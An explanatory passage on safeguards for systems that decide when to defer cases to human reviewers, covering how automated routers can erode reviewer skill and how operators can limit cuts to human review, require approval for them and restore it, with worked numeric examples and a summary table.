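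The method can be adapted to moderation. Suppose half of the posts of some type are harmful, and a strict reviewer removes 98% of the harmful ones but also 40% of the harmless ones. The reviewer is right 79% of the time and the model is right 85% of the time, so a rule based on overall accuracy would never consult the reviewer. But the reviewer's "keep" decisions are right 97% of the time. If the system accepts every "keep" and lets the model decide the rest, it is right on almost 89% of posts, provided the model is equally accurate on both kinds of post and errs independently of the reviewer.

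The reviewer stays in work, and the system keeps learning about them. The difficulty is that the system must learn the correction while it decides whether the answers are worth buying. Early on, the correction is poor, so a useful expert looks expensive. If the system stops asking, it can't improve the correction. The paper deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty, and the system asks when the following is positive:

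> expected error of its own forecast − expected error of the corrected answer − fee + bonus

The bonus also covers the error from an unfinished correction. Under the paper's assumptions, total regret then grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. On four test streams, the method had lower average costs than seven rules that used answers unchanged.

The bonus doesn't guarantee that people keep getting questions. When the researchers raised the fee to 50 times its base level on the Jena data, the share of rounds with a question fell from 96% to 0.1%. An operator who sets a high fee for reviewers' time would see the same effect. The method also needs the outcome of every case, including those on which it asked nobody. Its experts were forecasting models and simulated sensors rather than people.

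People who answer questions without deciding cases get practice if the operator tells them the right answers afterwards. But they have less control than reviewers whose decisions stand, and a system that corrects their answers can misclassify a warning as bias and overrule it.

### Reviewing cases for their labels

When only human review reveals the right answer, the router also needs reviews to find the model's mistakes. Lykouris and Weng show that, in content moderation, a confidence bound alone can miss these mistakes. Their system weighs the loss that reviewing the current post would avoid against the delay the review would add to the queue.

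In an example with invented numbers, the platform estimates that each post of a new type will cause a loss of 0.8 if left up and 1.0 if removed. The estimate for leaving a post up is very uncertain, and the true loss could be as high as 12. The loss from removing it could be at most 1.5. The better choice would therefore lose at most 1.5 per post, while the delay from a review would add a loss of 2. A rule based on optimism about the current post sends none of these posts to review, and the platform leaves them up because 0.8 is less than 1.0. If the true loss from leaving them up is 10, the platform loses 10 on every post and never finds out.

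Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second way into review. When choosing the wrong default could cause a large loss, the system sends the post to a separate queue to get its label, and reviewers handle it ahead of the others. This queue holds at most one post at a time, so it can't crowd out ordinary reviews. In their analysis, the extra loss from learning shrinks towards zero over time, and in simulations the method did better than optimism alone.

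They prefer this to reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, which wastes capacity when few posts arrive and can't adapt when many do. But posts chosen because the model is uncertain about them are not a random sample, so they can't replace the probe cases that measure human performance. The analysis also assumes that reviewers always see a post's true harm, so it leaves out the doubts about human accuracy that drive the loop.

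When the operator cuts staff, a rule that accounts for delays sends a smaller share of cases to humans, even if nobody's accuracy has changed. The queue gets longer, so the rule assigns a higher delay penalty to each review and the router defers less. Lykouris and Weng compare their method with the best use of the reviewers available, so this fall doesn't count as a failure in their measure of loss.

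### Changing how strongly the router reacts

The safeguards so far improve the evidence, while others change what the router does with it. Huang and Vishnoi test two such changes in their equations for a person's skill θ, the fraction *p* of tasks the person delegates, and the AI's skill *a*. Both leave the skill equation alone and change how delegation responds to the performance gap

> *D* = (1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²

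which is positive when the AI does better. In the original model, delegation changes at the rate κ*p*(1 − *p*)*D*. The conservative update reads

> κ*p*(1 − *p*) × *D* if the AI does better
>
> κ*p*(1 − *p*) × α*D* if the person does better

With α = 2, people take work back from the AI twice as fast when they outperform it, but delegation still rises at the same rate as before when the AI outperforms them.

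With the equations' default values, a person with a skill of 0.6, above the AI's 0.5, can start by delegating up to about 43% of tasks and still reach full skill. The conservative update rule raises that limit to about 48%. For a person with a skill of 0.4, the limit stays at 24% because the rule changes nothing until they overtake the AI. A router with this rule would return work faster to reviewers who are ahead of the model, but it wouldn't help those who have already fallen behind.

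The other change adds a cost λ to delegation:

> κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)² − λ]

This has the same effect as using a less skilled AI. With λ = 0.11, delegation responds as if the AI's skill were 0.4 instead of 0.5. The person with a skill of 0.4 can now start out delegating up to 43% of tasks instead of 24%. The drawback is that people keep some tasks the AI would do better, until their skill catches up.

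In a router, this becomes a credit for practice. In the earlier example, the router sends a case to people only if they add at least 6 points of accuracy, which is the penalty for using a human decision. A 1-point credit lowers that threshold to 5 points. The table shows the long-run results for the three versions of that example, with the full 6-point penalty for each human decision subtracted from the net gain.

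| Effect of lost practice on skill | Human share, no credit | Human share, with credit | Net gain, no credit | Net gain, with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 0.80 points | 0.75 points |
| Weak | 40% | 57% | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Strong, starting at 38% | 0% | 68% | 0 | 2.9 points |

If practice makes no difference, the credit loses the equivalent of 5 correct answers per 10,000 cases. If practice matters a lot, the credit moves the tipping point from a 40% share to about 22%, and the team recovers. These numbers are invented, but as long as the credit is small, the possible loss would still be much smaller than the possible gain. A large credit could lose many more correct answers, and a credit doesn't help if the router's estimate of people is wrong by more than the credit.

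### Limiting the cuts and approving them

An operator can also limit how far the human share falls each period. In the earlier example of two years of cuts, the share fell from 40% to 4%. With a limit of 2 points a quarter, the share would still be 24% after two years, and team accuracy would be 77.1% instead of 75.4%.

The limit slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. In the example with a strong practice effect, a team that starts at 38% still loses all its cases. The delay is useful if somebody tests people in the meantime and each period is long enough for a loss of skill to show up. A weekly limit of 1 point allows a cut of 26 points in six months, so an operator should also cap the total for the year.

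The router should cut human review slowly but restore it quickly, rather than slow every change. Huang and Vishnoi prove that slower adaptation helps people who are less skilled than the AI, because they have more time to learn before they delegate too much. But it harms people who are more skilled than the AI and already delegate a lot, because they take work back too slowly. Slowing adaptation by reducing κ from 3 to 1 raises the initial delegation limit from 24% to about 29% for a person with a skill of 0.4, but lowers it from 43% to about 38% for a person with a skill of 0.6.

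A limit also delays justified cuts. If a much better model means that people should review 10% of cases, getting there from 40% at 2 points a quarter takes almost four years. The operator can allow a larger cut when a manager approves it based on the results of a same-case test.

Approving each cut separately can hide the total damage. The first cut in the example, from 40% to 30%, removes cases on which people are on average 6.5 points more accurate than the model. It loses 0.65 points of accuracy and saves reviewing time worth 0.6 points, so a manager could reasonably approve it. Every later cut also looks small. The manager should instead see a test on all the cases that people have stopped reviewing since the last thorough review. After two years, people are on average 7.8 points more accurate on those cases, a difference that a test with about 600 cases would probably detect.

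The person who approves cuts to the share of cases humans review may tire and approve them too easily, as can happen to people who sign off an AI agent's plans. One remedy is to let approvals expire, so that the share returns to its previous level unless somebody renews the cut with new evidence. The approver should also not be someone whose budget benefits from the cut. Mou and colleagues warn that records of an expert's correctness could be used to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral. Managers can use team results alone to decide on a cut.

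### Restoring human review

When the tests show that people have lost cases they should have kept, the operator can first freeze the share of cases that people review. This stops the router from cutting that share further while the operator investigates, but it does not restore skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, freezing delegation at 50% leads to a skill of 0.33, and freezing it later, when people delegate more, leads to lower skill.

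Next, the operator gives people probe cases of the kinds they used to decide. If people do as well as before, only the estimate was wrong, and the operator can correct it and return the cases at once. If they do worse, restoring the old estimate will fail. For example, if the operator resets the router's estimate to 90% for the reviewers whose accuracy fell from 90% to 84%, the router sends the posts back to them. Errors then rise from 12 to 16 in 100, because the model's accuracy stayed at 88%. The reviewers' new answers lower the estimate, and the router takes the posts away again, with seemingly stronger evidence for doing so.

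Restoring the old division of work can fail for the same reason. In the skill model, a person with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 20% of tasks recovers fully. If their skill has fallen to 0.2, they can delegate only about 7% and still recover, so delegating 20% takes them to the lowest skill. To recover, they must do nearly everything themselves for a while. Recovery also takes longer the more skill they have lost. With no delegation, climbing back to 0.4 takes more than twice as long from 0.05 as from 0.2.

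Retraining therefore takes less work if it starts early. Reviewers can decide past cases and then learn the right answers, or decide current cases while the model's answer takes effect. They need easy cases as well as hard ones. Testing them on a new round of probe cases then shows whether the training worked, since they may do well on the training cases only because they remember them.

After that, the operator raises the share of cases people review in steps and overrules the router where necessary. Suppose the team in the strong practice example has fallen to 30% of cases. At their present skill, the best share for them is 25%, so a router left alone would cut their share again. The operator has to raise it past the tipping point of 40%. At 42%, the net gain at first drops from 0.24 points to 0.13, because people get more cases before their skill improves, and then rises to about 0.9.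 From there the router sends them more cases on its own. The initial loss is larger for a team that has lost all its cases. Giving it 42% straight away causes a net loss of 1.9 points until skill returns.

If the operator has also let reviewers go, human review can return only as fast as new reviewers are trained. Suppose a platform with 10,000 cases a day needs 120 reviewers to decide 40% of them and has kept 12 to decide 4%. If each reviewer can train two newcomers in three months, the team grows to 36, then 108, and reaches 120 only after nine months. Starting with three reviewers, it would take a year. Correcting the estimate takes a minute, but if the router then defers more cases than the staff can handle, the queue grows, and a rule that accounts for delays will soon stop deferring again.

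Each step should last long enough for the team to adjust and for a new same-case test. The operator should decide in advance what result would end the attempt. If the model has improved so much that trained reviewers no longer beat it on these cases, people should review only the share needed for the floor's purposes.

| Safeguard | Link it acts on | How it can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
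| Random exploration | Missing evidence | Fades, or gives each reviewer too few cases | Theory; simulated experts and recorded human labels |
| Upper confidence bound | Cuts based on a few unlucky answers | Keeps weak reviewers longer; ignores difficulty | Theory and simulation |
| Expiry of old estimates | Old evidence that never changes | Prior too low, or expiry too fast | Theory; tests with forecasting models as experts |
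| Asking without deferring | Missing evidence, and practice if people get feedback | Stops when questions cost too much | Theory; tests with forecasting models and simulated sensors |
| Review for labels | Unseen errors by the model | Assumes that reviewers are always right | Theory and simulation |
| Conservative update | Work returning too slowly to people | No help to people already behind the model | Theory and simulation |
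| Delegation cost or practice credit | Loss of practice | Set too low, or applied to wrong estimates | Theory and simulation |
| Limit on cuts | Speed of the whole loop | Delays the loss without preventing it | Indirect, from theory on the speed of adaptation |
| Approval on same-case evidence | Cuts that nobody examines | Routine approval; each cut looks small | No direct test known |
| Freeze, retrain and restore | Lost skill and staff | Starts too late, or stops below the tipping point | Theory for parts; no test of the whole procedure known |
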